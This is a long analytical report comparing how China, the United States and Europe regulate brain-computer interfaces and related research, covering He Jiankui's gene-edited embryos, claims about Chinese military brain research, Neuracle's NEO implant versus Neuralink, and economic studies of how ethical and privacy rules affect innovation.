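The case people cite most often as proof of Chinese laxity involved gene editing, not brain research. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos to make them resistant to HIV. Chinese guidelines from 2003 already forbade such work but carried no criminal penalty. A court in Shenzhen instead convicted him of practising medicine illegally. It found that he and two colleagues had forged an ethics approval, and sentenced him to three years in prison.

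He Jiankui broke Chinese rules, so his case is poor evidence that the government permitted such experiments and much better evidence that nobody was enforcing the rules. He was able to recruit couples, edit embryos and establish pregnancies, and a foreign journalist exposed the project before any Chinese authority acted publicly. Several American scientists knew of his plans and kept quiet.

China then changed its law, which now sets a heavier explicit penalty for implanting edited embryos than American federal law does. Since March 2021, anyone who implants an edited or cloned human embryo can face up to seven years in prison in serious cases. Order 818 also requires hospitals to keep records permanently when research involves offspring, and it bans clinical research that raises "significant ethical issues", a phrase broad enough to give officials a lot of discretion. The United States has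 no equivalent criminal offence, but Congress uses its annual spending laws to stop the FDA from considering applications for trials involving edited embryos. EU law prohibits gene-therapy trials that alter a person's inheritable genes.

### Surgery for addiction

Brain surgery for drug addiction is a closer comparison to BCIs. In the early 2000s, Chinese hospitals treated hundreds of heroin users by destroying small parts of the brain involved in reward. The damage is permanent, and doctors were selling the operation before careful trials had shown that it worked. In 2004 the health ministry stopped hospitals from offering it as a routine treatment, but some surgeons continued, describing it as research.

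Later trials used deep brain stimulation instead of destroying tissue. Surgeons implant electrodes that deliver a current and can be switched off or removed. In 2019 the Associated Press found eight registered trials of the technique for drug addiction, six of them in China. By then the FDA had allowed one in West Virginia, where surgeons operated on their first patient that November. American regulators evidently did not think such an experiment was unethical in itself.

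Consent to brain surgery for addiction is harder to trust in China, because the police can send drug users to compulsory treatment for two years or more. Someone who agrees to surgery under that threat may do so only because it seems less bad than compulsory treatment, yet the consent form would look the same as an American one. American patients can also face prison for drug offences, but China puts more pressure on drug users because it can lock them up for drug use without a trial.

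The history of these operations suggests a pattern in which Chinese hospitals adopt a treatment early, sometimes for profit, and the ministry intervenes after it has spread. The same thing happened in July 2025, when the health authorities banned an operation on the neck's lymph vessels that hospitals had been offering for Alzheimer's disease without good evidence.

### Lapses in the United States and Europe

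Surgeons elsewhere have also ignored the rules. In 2010 and 2011 two neurosurgeons at the University of California, Davis, put bacteria into the head wounds of three people with deadly brain tumours, hoping that an infection would fight the cancer. The patients had agreed, but the surgeons lacked the required ethics approval. The university barred them from research on human subjects.

In Sweden, Paolo Macchiarini implanted synthetic windpipes in three patients at the Karolinska University Hospital, with little evidence that the method could work. All three later died. The Karolinska Institute at first cleared him of misconduct, despite complaints from colleagues. A Swedish appeal court sentenced him to two and a half years in prison in 2023, twelve years after the first operation, while the Chinese court took about thirteen months to convict He.

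American oversight of BCIs themselves has also had gaps. In 2022 Reuters reported that Neuralink employees had complained that rushed animal experiments were causing needless suffering. The agriculture department later found no violations beyond an earlier incident the company had reported itself. But the FDA inspected Neuralink's animal laboratory after it had already allowed human trials. In June 2023, less than a month after Neuralink announced that permission, inspectors found problems with the laboratory's record-keeping and quality control.

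Patients can be badly treated without anyone breaking a rule. Second Sight, a Californian company, sold retinal implants to more than 350 people in Europe, the United States and elsewhere, then stopped supporting them when it ran short of money. Some users lost their artificial sight when a part failed, but the hardware remained in their eyes. American and European regulators had approved the device without making sure that anyone would maintain it.

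### Where China is looser and where it is stricter

On paper, China is stricter than the United States in several areas that people accuse it of neglecting. It requires a second ethics review for many implant studies, has a national privacy law that binds companies, and checks chatbots before launch. It is looser than Europe on emotion monitoring at work and school, and on brain stimulators sold as wellness products. The three have similar enough requirements for permission to test a high-risk implant that it is wrong to call China lax in general.

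China's clearest weakness is that it has no independent check on the state. This matters most for surveillance and for research on people the state can detain. A paralysed volunteer in a Shanghai hospital is less at risk from it, because the surgeon and the regulator both have good reasons to want the operation to go well.

Enforcement is the hardest part to judge. The 2023 measures require institutions to register implant studies on a national platform and report on them every year, but do not require the platform to publish how often committees refuse a study. Military work is even less visible because the measures leave national security and state secrets to other rules, even though a science committee of China's Central Military Commission helped issue them.

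Counting scandals won't show whether China is laxer, because lawsuits, inspection reports and the press expose failures in America and Europe. Chinese journalists have exposed medical abuses too, but censors can stop them. A short list of known Chinese abuses could therefore reflect either good enforcement or concealment. The cases that did surface, He Jiankui's edited embryos and the addiction operations, suggest that enforcement has been much weaker than the written rules, at least until a scandal forces officials to act.

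## How claims about secret military brain research are checked

A secret military laboratory may not leave the court records or patient complaints that a hospital scandal usually does, so outsiders often have only an official's word for what happens there. One example is the best-known accusation against China. In December 2020 John Ratcliffe, then US Director of National Intelligence, wrote in the Wall Street Journal that China had "conducted human testing on members of the People's Liberation Army" in the hope of giving soldiers "biologically enhanced capabilities". He added, "There are no ethical boundaries to Beijing's pursuit of power."

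Nobody without a security clearance can check that directly, but anyone can ask five questions about it:

1. Who makes the claim, and what access and interests do they have?
2. What exactly do they allege?
3. What evidence have they published?
4. What evidence comes from anyone else?
5. What would we expect to see if the claim were false?

### Ratcliffe's claim about Chinese soldiers

Ratcliffe oversaw all the American intelligence agencies. Robert Delaney of the South China Morning Post quoted him as saying that only the president had access to more intelligence. So Ratcliffe could well have known about such tests, and very few people were in a position to contradict him.

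Ratcliffe also had political reasons to speak. He had about seven weeks left in office, and Local 10's *US intelligence director says China is top threat to America* (2020) described the Trump administration as stepping up its rhetoric to pressure President-elect Biden to be tough on China. In Axios' *Ratcliffe's long-term China play* (2020), he said he hoped the agencies would keep China as their priority whoever was president. Leading Democrats agreed that the agencies should pay more attention to China, but their agreement did not confirm any tests on soldiers.

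Intelligence analysts disagreed with Ratcliffe about another subject in the same article, China's attempts to influence American politics. An internal review in January 2021 found that politics had affected the agencies' work on election interference. Senior officials had pushed for more emphasis on China, while some China analysts had held back because they disliked the administration's policies. The review did not cover the claim about soldiers, but it means that a director's public statement may not be his agencies' agreed view.

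Ratcliffe's allegation is vague. He did not mention the brain, describe a method, give a number or say whether the soldiers consented. His words could describe a trial of a stay-awake pill on willing volunteers. A few days later he made a much stronger claim on television, that China was "literally trying to alter the DNA" of its troops (Washington Examiner, 2020). Evidence for the first claim would not support the second. Neither claim, even if true, would show that China has "no ethical boundaries", because that depends on consent and oversight.

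Ratcliffe published no evidence. According to Futurism's *Genetic Enhancements*, neither he nor the CIA nor the Chinese government answered NBC's request for details. Snopes' *Is China Genetically Engineering 'Super Soldiers'?* (2021) found nothing to support the genetic version of the claim.

Elsa Kania, an American researcher who studies the Chinese military, co-wrote a 2019 paper that gives some evidence of its interest in gene editing and other kinds of enhancement, mainly from comments by Chinese strategists. But in the BBC's *The myth and reality of the super soldier*, she was sceptical of Ratcliffe's remarks and stressed how far such ambitions were from what the technology could do. The history of gene editing supports her scepticism. Editing embryos would be one of the more plausible ways to make an enhanced soldier, but scientists first used CRISPR, the main gene-editing tool, in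 human cells around 2013. Anyone edited with it as an embryo would have been at most about seven when Ratcliffe wrote.

China called the article a "miscellany of lies", which it would probably have done whether the claim was true or false, so the denial is very weak evidence. The reaction of Ratcliffe's successor, Avril Haines, might be better evidence, since she inherited his files. When the BBC asked whether she shared his assessment, her office said she had not commented. Suppose, for illustration, that a new director would publicly back a true claim 60% of the time and a false one 20% of the time. Someone who started at even odds and heard no endorsement should lower their estimate that the claim is true to one in three. If new directors almost never comment on such things, her silence should barely change the estimate.

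The mild version of the claim is quite likely true, because large armies routinely test ways to keep soldiers alert. Nobody has published support for the strong version. Yet people have already used the claim to argue for more research. The Taipei Times acknowledged in an editorial that the Trump administration had provided no evidence, then urged Taiwan to consider an ethical framework allowing comparable research, so that it could stay militarily competitive.

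### The sanctions over "brain-control weaponry"

A year later, the Biden administration restricted exports to China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences and 11 of its institutes. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2021) states that the academy used biotechnology to support the Chinese military, "to include purported brain-control weaponry".

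A committee of several government departments, including Defense and State, which had access to intelligence, made the decision. Its members had no obvious interest in proving Ratcliffe right, since he belonged to the other party, but they wanted to keep American technology away from the Chinese military. The US Treasury announced measures against other Chinese firms on the same day.

The legal threshold for a listing is fairly low. The committee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that an organisation is involved in activities against American interests, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. It can add a name by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one. The academy belongs to the Chinese army, so it supports the military almost by definition. The committee could therefore have lawfully listed the academy even if no brain weapon existed.

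"Brain-control weaponry" could also mean two different things. *Minds at War* (Kania, 2020) explains that Chinese military writers use one term for controlling machines with the brain, mainly through BCIs, and another for controlling an enemy's brain. The first could describe a drone that a pilot steers by thought, while the second would describe a weapon that no country is known to have. Major General He Fuchu, a former president of the academy, has predicted "a new brain-control weaponry" that would interfere with people's consciousness. The American notice uses nearly the same phrase, but nobody has shown that officials took it from him. CCAS, an Indian research centre on China, summarised a Financial Times report in which a senior American official listed "brain machine interfaces" among the concerns, which fits the first meaning better.

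Janes' *US blacklists more Chinese entities* noted that the Commerce Department did not elaborate on the phrase. The best independent evidence is Kania's finding that scientists at the academy's Institute of Military Cognition and Brain Science were working on brain-computer interfaces, using scalp recordings and implants in macaque monkeys. This is good evidence of military research, but not of a weapon. The American list does not name that institute, though the institute may be listed under an older name, and the restrictions also cover its parent academy.

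If the accusation were false, the public might never find out, because the academy has little reason to explain its work to an American court. The Chinese phone maker Xiaomi did go to court in 2021, to challenge its place on a separate Pentagon list of firms with military links. The government's evidence included an award to Xiaomi's founder and the company's investments in 5G and AI. A judge found this evidence too weak and blocked the restrictions, and the Pentagon then removed Xiaomi from the list. The academy's military links are not in doubt, but the Xiaomi case shows that the US government can list an organization on weak evidence.

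### What open sources can show

Outsiders can also look for traces of military research in public records. Each kind of record has its own blind spots.

| Source | What it can show | What it can miss or exaggerate |
|---|---|---|
| Military writings | What officers hope for and fear | Whether anything works, or whether commanders agree |
| Budgets | Priorities and rough scale | Classified spending; the purpose of broad programmes |
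| Patents | Specific inventions and their owners | Secret inventions; patents that nobody uses |
| Trial registries | Planned studies, hospitals and sponsors | Classified studies; pressure on volunteers |
| Publication counts | Activity, contacts and changes over time | Secret results; how good or useful the work is |

Military writings are the easiest sources to read too much into, because a thesis or forecast doesn't prove that an army has built anything. Kania describes Chinese officers who imagine networks linking commanders' brains. She also describes a 2016 doctoral thesis from the academy that presented CRISPR as one of three main technologies for enhancing troops, but she warns that the feasibility of some of these ideas "remains to be seen". In 2019, American military scientists similarly forecast that soldiers could have direct brain-machine links by 2050.

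Budgets are more useful when they show spending on individual projects. China publishes a total for defence but few project figures. Kania established that a science commission under the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, was funding projects on military brain science and human enhancement, but she gives no amounts. The United States publishes far more, though it also has classified programmes.

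Inventors must disclose an invention to get an ordinary patent, but China and the United States can both keep patent applications secret on security grounds. Public databases therefore omit many of the inventions most relevant to military brain research. The databases can also make progress look greater than it is, because Chinese local governments spent years paying people to file patents.

Trial registries are harder to interpret when a military hospital is involved. The People's Liberation Army General Hospital supported work at Nankai University on a BCI that surgeons insert through a blood vessel. But the hospital also treats civilians, so its involvement doesn't prove a military purpose, any more than an American military hospital's would. Early implant trials may also be unregistered, because they are often small feasibility studies of medical devices, which American law exempts from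 registration.

Publication counts can be most useful for detecting secret research when they fall. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and correctly guessed that they were working on a bomb. Analysts can look for similar gaps in brain research, but a scientist may also stop publishing because they changed jobs or their experiments failed.

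### CSET's count of Chinese papers

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown, worked with King's College London on the most thorough open-source study of Chinese brain-computer interface (BCI) research. The researchers wanted to know how much work in China could help healthy people think better or link their minds to machines, rather than treat patients.

The researchers began with 1,562 papers from 2020 to 2022 that mentioned brain-computer interfaces and had authors in China. Two neuroscientists independently judged whether each paper showed current or potential use for "cognitive enhancement beyond restoring lost functionality". They agreed on only 106. The researchers added 35 papers from other searches, then followed co-authors and references to find more. After several rounds of checking, they had 663 papers. A separate patent search produced 346 records, of which they kept 114.

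Most of the papers used scalp recordings (EEG), and far fewer used implants. Surprisingly many were about detecting emotions, compared with BCI research in general. Nine papers discussed ethics. Around 84% of the papers came only from Chinese institutions, and 50 had a co-author in the United States, including 16 with a co-author at the University of California San Diego.

The two neuroscientists also assessed the work. Jennifer Wang, an adviser to government research programmes, saw a strong push towards practical uses for the general public, such as detecting tired drivers. Max Riesenhuber, a professor at Georgetown, thought scalp-based systems could already extract useful information about attention, fatigue or mood. But he dismissed their use for steering drones as "gimmicks at this point", because ordinary hand controls work much better. He was more impressed by the Chinese work on implants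 and expected it to soon produce high-capacity devices that require less invasive surgery. The study's overall assessment was that Chinese research is about as sophisticated as American and British work.

That comparison rests mainly on the experts' judgement, because the researchers did not collect a matching set of American or British papers. The category is also broad because it includes "potential" uses, and a better decoder for paralysed patients could potentially help healthy people too. The search started partly from about 20 organisations and 50 people CSET had already identified, so it is not very surprising that eight of the ten BCI organisations in an earlier CSET study turned up again. A better check is that 13 of 15 working scientists who won a Chinese BCI award in 2023 had papers in the collection.

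The study is weak evidence about secret military work because the researchers deliberately left out military applications, apart from some attention to subjects such as drone control. Even so, 24 of the papers, or nearly 4%, had a first author from the National University of Defense Technology, which belongs to the army. Some Chinese military scientists evidently publish openly, but the papers cannot show what else these scientists do, or whether soldiers who took part in experiments were free to refuse.

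CSET has interests as well. Its lead analyst on the study, William Hannas, used to be the CIA's senior expert on open sources about China. The researchers recommend a programme to monitor Chinese BCI research and offer to help set it up. This doesn't make their counts wrong, and they describe their method in enough detail for others to repeat much of it, whereas nobody can check Ratcliffe's statement that way.

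### Reading American programmes the same way

Someone in Beijing who applied CSET's method to the United States would find plenty of military brain research. Mantellassi and Madziwa credit the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, with breakthroughs in neurotechnology. One of its programmes developed prosthetic arms. Jan Scheuermann, a paralysed volunteer, used brain implants to control a robotic arm and later to fly a simulated plane.

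Other DARPA programmes were not primarily medical. In 2017 the agency funded research on stimulating nerves to help people learn skills such as foreign languages faster. In 2018 it announced Next-Generation Nonsurgical Neurotechnology, a programme that aimed to give able-bodied service members a brain-computer interface that needed no surgery. DARPA planned to end the programme with a demonstration in which someone used the interface with a military system such as drones or cyber defences.

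Chinese plans for brain-controlled drones and DARPA's similar plans should be judged by the same standard, whether as evidence of a weapons programme or only of interest in exploring an idea. Riesenhuber's doubts about steering drones through the scalp apply to both countries' plans. Governments also read each other's plans. Kania reports that the Chinese military was concerned about DARPA's decision to open a biotechnology office, and she told Defense One (2018) that the Chinese army was exploring ways to enhance people's perception and decision-making on the battlefield.

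Ratcliffe's wording also fits American research. In the 1990s, US Army researchers tested modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, on helicopter pilots. Kania lists it among China's interests. Air Force researchers later kept service members awake overnight to compare electrical brain stimulation with caffeine. An unfriendly official could truthfully say that America had conducted human testing on its troops in the hope of enhancing them, but that would not show that America had "no ethical boundaries".

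The United States publishes more about its ethical arrangements than China does. DARPA recruited independent legal and ethical experts to advise the nonsurgical programme and consider how people might use its results. Pentagon rules require ethics review for research on people, and senior approval if that research is classified. They also forbid officers to pressure subordinates into taking part. China's 2023 ethics measures leave work involving state secrets to other rules, so outsiders have less information to judge it by.

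These rules give a mistreated volunteer something to cite, but they are much better evidence of what the Pentagon expects than of what happens in a classified laboratory. DARPA's advisers could not simply shut down a project, and American agencies have broken ethical rules in secret before, as the CIA did in its MKUltra drug experiments. Courts, journalists and Congress can expose such abuses, though often only years later.

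### A real weapons programme and an imaginary missile gap

Two Cold War cases show that people can badly misjudge such claims, either by dismissing true ones or by believing false ones. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the treaty that bans biological weapons, then secretly expanded its work on them, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make civilian medicines. In April 1979 an anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected an accident at a military laboratory, while the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat.

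Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and a leading expert on such weapons, examined the Soviet explanation in the 1980s and found it plausible. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain and described a far larger programme than most Western experts had imagined. It had employed tens of thousands of people. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the outbreak. Meselson could now investigate in the city, and he found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the military site.

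Many of the objections that people now raise against Ratcliffe could have been raised in 1985 against claims about the Soviet programme. The accusers were hostile to Moscow and kept much of their evidence secret, and a respected scientist thought there was an innocent explanation. The programme existed anyway. But a sceptic in 1985 would also have had to explain dozens of deaths near a military laboratory. Nobody has publicly reported a comparable event that points to secret brain experiments on Chinese soldiers.

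The missile gap was a mistake in the other direction, in which American intelligence overestimated a rival. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, American intelligence estimates allowed for as many as 500 Soviet intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about his missiles, the US Air Force wanted more of its own, and John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the claim that America was falling behind. By September 1961, satellite photographs had helped persuade the intelligence agencies that the Soviets had only 10 to 25 launchers, and the real number was probably four. America was well ahead, and it went on to build hundreds more missiles.

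In this case, the accused government had encouraged the false claim. That is a reason to be careful with Chinese generals' predictions about brain weapons, since officers may exaggerate to impress a rival or win funding at home. The Soviet biological programme shows that a government's silence and denials are no more reliable.

Two famous cases suggest what kind of evidence could settle such an accusation, though not how often such accusations are true. Satellites could count missile launchers, but they cannot distinguish a room where doctors treat injured soldiers from one where they experiment on healthy ones. In this respect brain research is much more like biological weapons research, where the best evidence came from people who had worked inside the programme. The difficulty of telling treatment from experiment would also make a treaty on military brain research hard to verify.

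So a government should neither assume that an accusation like Ratcliffe's is true nor dismiss it because the evidence is secret. It can, for instance, look for witnesses and ask independent scientists whether the alleged experiments are feasible, even if it can't tell whether the accusation is true. These steps do little harm if the accusation is false. Weakening protections for its own soldiers would put them at risk whether or not Ratcliffe was right. The government might also gain nothing from this even if he was, because he alleged that China had tested soldiers in the hope of enhancing them, not that the tests had worked.

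## Whether looser rules produce a lead

The achievements of medical implants are much easier to check than those of secret military research, because companies and regulators publish dates, patient numbers and prices. The most useful case is Neuracle's implant, NEO, which China approved for sale on 13 March 2026. Many people took the approval as proof that China's approach works.

### What China approved

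NEO helps people who can't grasp objects because of a spinal injury in the neck. The implant is a disc 26 mm wide and less than 6 mm thick, according to 陈 (2026), in *硬币”入脑，“意念控物”不再虚无缥缈*. In an operation that takes about an hour and a half, surgeons set it into a hollow in the skull and lay eight electrodes on the membrane around the brain. A coil outside the head powers the implant through the skin, so it needs no battery. The electrodes do not touch brain tissue, as Gong reported in *World's First BCI Device Registration Approved* (2026), although Reuters, on the day of NEO's approval, described invasive systems like NEO as having electrodes inserted directly into the brain.

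Eight electrodes are enough because the software only has to recognise whether the user is trying to grasp. If so, an air-powered glove closes the hand, and the hand opens when the user stops trying. An early volunteer, a man in his fifties who had been paralysed for more than ten years, needed ten minutes to calibrate the system. Six months after surgery, he could use the system to move an object to a chosen spot within ten seconds on every attempt. Without it, he managed this 35% of the time.

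The American firm Paradromics makes a competing implant and has no reason to overstate Neuracle's results. According to its *China's Recent Developments and What They Mean for the U.S*, surgeons implanted Neuracle's NEO implant in 36 people, four in a small first study and 32 in a larger one at several hospitals. The researchers followed them for 18 months and reported no serious harm related to the device.

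How much it helped is less clear. Fudan University's *World’s First BCI for Hand Movement Approved in China* (2026) reports that grasping improved in all 32 patients. 钛媒体's *脑机接口第一股，真的要来了？* reports that after six months, 68.8% (22 patients) had gained more than 6 points on a 57-point test of what they could do with a bare hand. Stroke researchers often treat a gain of about 6 points as the smallest that matters to a patient, so nearly a third of the patients may have improved too little to notice without the glove.

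None of these accounts describes a comparison group that trained without an implant. One patient, Dong, trained for at least six hours a day, which might have helped him even without the implant. Fudan University also reports that he removed the device two years after his operation, but it published the article only 16 months after the operation. The glove's immediate help is easier to believe than the longer-term recovery, because researchers can switch the system off and see the difference.

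### Two implants that started together

Neuralink first operated on a person in January 2024, three months after the first NEO operation. Neuralink's device is much more ambitious than NEO. Expansión's *Neuralink obtiene el aval de la FDA y avanza hacia la comercialización* (2026) describes 1,024 electrodes on 64 threads, each thinner than a human hair, which a robot inserts into the brain itself.

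| | NEO | Neuralink's N1 |
|---|---|---|
| Electrodes | 8, on the membrane around the brain | 1,024, inside the brain |
| Main use | Closing a glove | Controlling a computer |
| Power | Coil outside the head | Rechargeable battery in the implant |
| First human operation | October 2023 | January 2024 |
| People implanted | 36 by approval in March 2026 | 21 in January 2026; over 30 by November |
| Status in late November 2026 | On sale in China | Permission to start a pivotal trial |

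Neuralink announced on 25 November 2026 that the FDA would let it start that trial. The trial will include a limited number of people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually destroys the nerve cells controlling movement, according to Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026). Each will take part for about 24 months, unwire.hk reported in *Neuralink 腦機試驗獲批 首評估「漸凍症」患者長用操控電腦* (2026). The company must then apply for approval, and staff of the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology estimate that the FDA takes 12 to 18 months to review such an implant. If the first patients have surgery in early 2027 and Neuralink waits for two full years of results, it will be able to sell the device in 2030, or perhaps sooner if the FDA accepts a shorter follow-up.

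Neuracle's implant will probably have been on the market for years before Neuralink's goes on sale, although the two companies began human trials at almost the same time and had implanted similar numbers of people by late 2026.

### Why NEO arrived first

Most of the evidence suggests that the device's design explains the lead. An implant that stays outside the brain and recognises one intention is easier to make safe and to test than one with threads that enter brain tissue. The Next Web's *China just put its first commercial brain implant into a patient* also credits Neuracle's deliberately modest design.

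Neuralink's riskier design delayed its first human trial and caused problems after surgery. The FDA refused its first request to test the implant in people in 2022 and agreed the following year, as Scientific American reported in *China just approved its first brain implant for commercial use*. Employees told journalists that the agency was worried about the lithium battery, threads that might move, and whether surgeons could remove the device without damaging the brain. NEO has no battery and no threads in the brain. Within weeks of the first operation, some of Neuralink's threads did pull back, and the patient lost the use of some electrodes. Neuralink changed its software and said his performance recovered.

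The United States began implanting penetrating electrodes, the type that needs the most ethical caution, before China did and still has more patients with them. If lax rules had put NEO ahead, China should also lead in these riskier devices. American researchers have been putting penetrating electrodes into volunteers since 2004. StairMed, a Shanghai company whose electrodes go into the brain, first implanted its device in a person in March 2025, 14 months after Neuralink.

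There is little sign that lower ethical standards helped NEO. A hospital ethics committee approved the first study in April 2023. Conventus Law's *China Clears World's First Invasive Brain-Computer Interface For Commercial Use* explains that Chinese law required ethics review and written consent for such a trial, and forbade charging volunteers. The hospitals might not have followed these rules. But in 2023 the FDA let Neuralink try a more dangerous operation, so it's hard to see why American rules would have stopped NEO's trial.

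China may have accepted weaker evidence that the device works. In 2013 the FDA approved an epilepsy implant from the company NeuroPace after a trial with 191 patients, half of whom at first received no stimulation so that doctors could compare the groups. That is far better evidence than NEO's uncontrolled study of 32 people. But that year the FDA also approved Second Sight's retinal implant after a trial with 30 people, through a route for rare conditions that does not require proof of effectiveness. NEO's evidence would have been thin for the route NeuroPace used but about normal for the one Second Sight used.

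China's quick review probably saved NEO some months. The special route it used took an average of 180 days in 2024, and companies on that route work with reviewers before applying. If NEO had faced a 12- to 18-month review, it would have gone on sale between about September 2026 and March 2027, still well before Neuralink. This estimate is rough because 180 days is an average for many devices, and regulators may not count the time a company spends answering questions.

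The Chinese system may have an ethical problem, though. In 国家药监局's *关于发布优化全生命周期监管支持高端医疗器械创新发展有关举措的公告* (2025), the device regulator promised to help products covered by national industrial policy reach the market faster. A regulator with that job might find it hard to refuse a device that the government wants to succeed. In the same notice, the regulator promised more contact between applicants and reviewers, which the FDA also offers for important devices.

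State funding explains less than people often suppose. The brain-science fund that MERICS cites began only when NEO's trial was nearly over. 钛媒体's figures imply that Neuracle spent only about 64 million yuan ($9 million) on research and development in 2025. Investors valued the whole company at 4 billion yuan late that year, while Platt reports that Neuralink raised $600 million (more than 4 billion yuan) in a single round. The state also helped less visibly, through Tsinghua University, which co-developed the implant, and the public hospitals that ran the trial.

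Having reimbursement ready can't explain the approval either, because the insurance code came afterwards, though investors may have liked knowing that a pricing system was ready. The code also hasn't made NEO affordable. Paradromics reports that public insurance does not yet pay for the device, although Conventus Law treats the code as completing the path to reimbursement. The total cost is between 300,000 and 500,000 yuan (about $41,000 to $69,000), and the official fee of about $900 covers only the procedure.

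Faster recruitment was an advantage. If the 32 main patients all had six months of follow-up before the approval, surgeons must have implanted the 36 devices in less than two years. Neuralink had 21 participants two years after its first operation. China has more patients, and 11 hospitals took part. People may also agree more readily to an operation that leaves the brain untouched. Nothing in the published record suggests that doctors pressured anyone to volunteer.

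NEO gives China a lead in products on sale, but not necessarily in technology. Paradromics argues that the United States is ahead technically, because devices that record individual neurons could eventually control a full robotic arm. Paradromics has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells that kind of device, but NEO was indeed approved for a narrower task.

### Checking the figures in the debate

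The Commission staff's figures for new neurological treatments, a 5.9% chance of approval and an 11.1-year wait, describe drugs, so they are a poor guide to how a brain-implant company would fare under American regulation. The 5.9% is the share of drugs entering Phase I, the first stage of human trials, that eventually win approval. Devices don't go through the same phases, and they fail for different reasons. An Alzheimer's drug may fail because it doesn't reach the right cells or doesn't slow the disease, and neither problem affects whether an electrode can detect an attempt to grasp.

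Even for drugs, a low success rate is poor evidence of excessive regulation, because a perfect regulator would still reject drugs that don't work. A much more relevant figure is the 12 to 18 months that the Commission's staff give for reviewing a new high-risk device. It covers only the time after a company applies, so it leaves out the trials, which usually take longer.

In *Innovation Under Regulatory Uncertainty*, Ariel Stern (2017) studied how long the FDA took to review high-risk devices. The first device of a new type took 7.2 months (34%) longer than those that followed. The delay had little to do with how novel the technology was, but it shrank substantially once the FDA published objective guidelines for its requirements. Stern could not randomly assign guidelines to devices, so the FDA may have written them first for the types it already found easiest to judge. Still, her results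 support the staff's proposal that the FDA explain its requirements better.

The staff's claim that the United States has no implantable BCI on sale is true only of permanent implants. In April 2025 the FDA cleared, for up to 30 days of use, a surface array that the American company Precision Neuroscience had tested in 37 patients. Paradromics values China's brain-science fund at $165 million, about a tenth of the actual figure.

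### When the United States restricted stem-cell funding

NEO is a single case, and Neuracle and Neuralink differed in so many ways that nobody can isolate the effect of the rules. Economists have had more success isolating a rule's effect when the rule changed on a known date. In August 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to existing cell lines, because deriving new ones means destroying embryos, which he thought wrong. Scientists could still use private money for research on new lines.

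Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated how much the policy reduced American research. They counted the papers that built on key stem-cell discoveries, then compared the American share with the share they expected based on other countries' output and on similar fields the policy did not affect. American research fell 35% to 40% below the expected level. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003, and it then shrank as researchers at elite universities and those with foreign partners found ways to continue.

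This is good evidence that an ethical constraint can reduce a country's research output, at least for a while. But the evidence covers only papers, not treatments, and the policy withheld funding as well as permission. A rule that didn't affect funding might have reduced output less. The recovery also depended on rich universities and foreign colleagues, so a country with few of either could lose more.

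A rival's gain might also have been an illusion. While American scientists were short of federal money, Hwang Woo-suk of Seoul National University became famous for apparently cloning human embryos and deriving stem cells from them. He had fabricated the results, and some of the eggs came from junior members of his team. *Science* retracted his papers in 2006. Looser supervision had briefly made South Korea appear to be ahead, but it then set the country back three years, because South Korea withdrew Hwang's licence and did not approve another project of this kind until 2009.

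### Police data and European privacy law

The best evidence for the advantage argument concerns data. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2023), Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman studied Chinese facial-recognition companies that won police contracts. A contract can give a company access to surveillance video, which it can also use to train software for shops or banks. But contracts also bring money and prestige, so to isolate the effect of the data, the researchers compared contracts from police forces with many cameras to contracts from forces with few.

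Companies with data-rich contracts later developed substantially more commercial software than companies with data-poor ones. The state's surveillance therefore seems to have helped its private industry beyond the value of the contracts. Europeans or Americans who object to mass surveillance may be giving up a commercial benefit.

The study is limited as evidence of a national lead because it counts software products without measuring their quality, and it compares Chinese companies with each other rather than with foreign ones. It also provides little evidence about implants, because street cameras don't record brain signals. A BCI company needs recordings from people who are trying to move or speak, and it can usually get those only from volunteers who cooperate for months.

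Studies of the GDPR examine the effects of stricter rules. In *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (2024), Mert Demirer, Diego Jiménez Hernández and colleagues used seven years of records from a large cloud-computing provider. After the GDPR took effect in May 2018, European firms stored 26% less data and did 15% less processing than comparable American firms. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the law had the same effect as a 20% rise in the cost of data.

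The law was meant to cause some of that reduction, and a firm loses nothing by deleting records it never needed. The researchers also saw only firms' activity with one provider. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler and colleagues followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the law drove out about a third of the available apps and halved the arrival of new ones. That is a large effect, though a count of apps gives a popular map and a forgotten torch app equal weight, and Google was tightening its requirements for developers in the same period.

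Privacy law can therefore slow companies that collect data from huge numbers of people. It should matter much less to a trial with 36 volunteers, who have all signed consent forms and see the researchers regularly. If BCIs become consumer products, with millions of people wearing headbands, the European evidence will become more relevant.

### Whether monkeys gave China a lead

Some Western scientists have moved to China to work with its research monkeys. Nikos Logothetis, a leading neuroscientist at a Max Planck institute in Tübingen, Germany, stopped his monkey experiments after an animal-rights activist secretly filmed in his laboratory. Prosecutors charged him with mistreating animals, and a court dropped the case in 2018. In 2020 he announced that he was moving to a new primate research centre in Shanghai.

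His move shows that public opposition to animal research can drive talented people out of a country. It is weaker evidence about the effect of rules, because his experiments had been legal and he left after threats and a prosecution. Nobody has measured the effect of such moves on national output the way Furman and colleagues did for stem cells. The known cases involve individual scientists, and those who stayed in Europe or switched to other methods get less attention.

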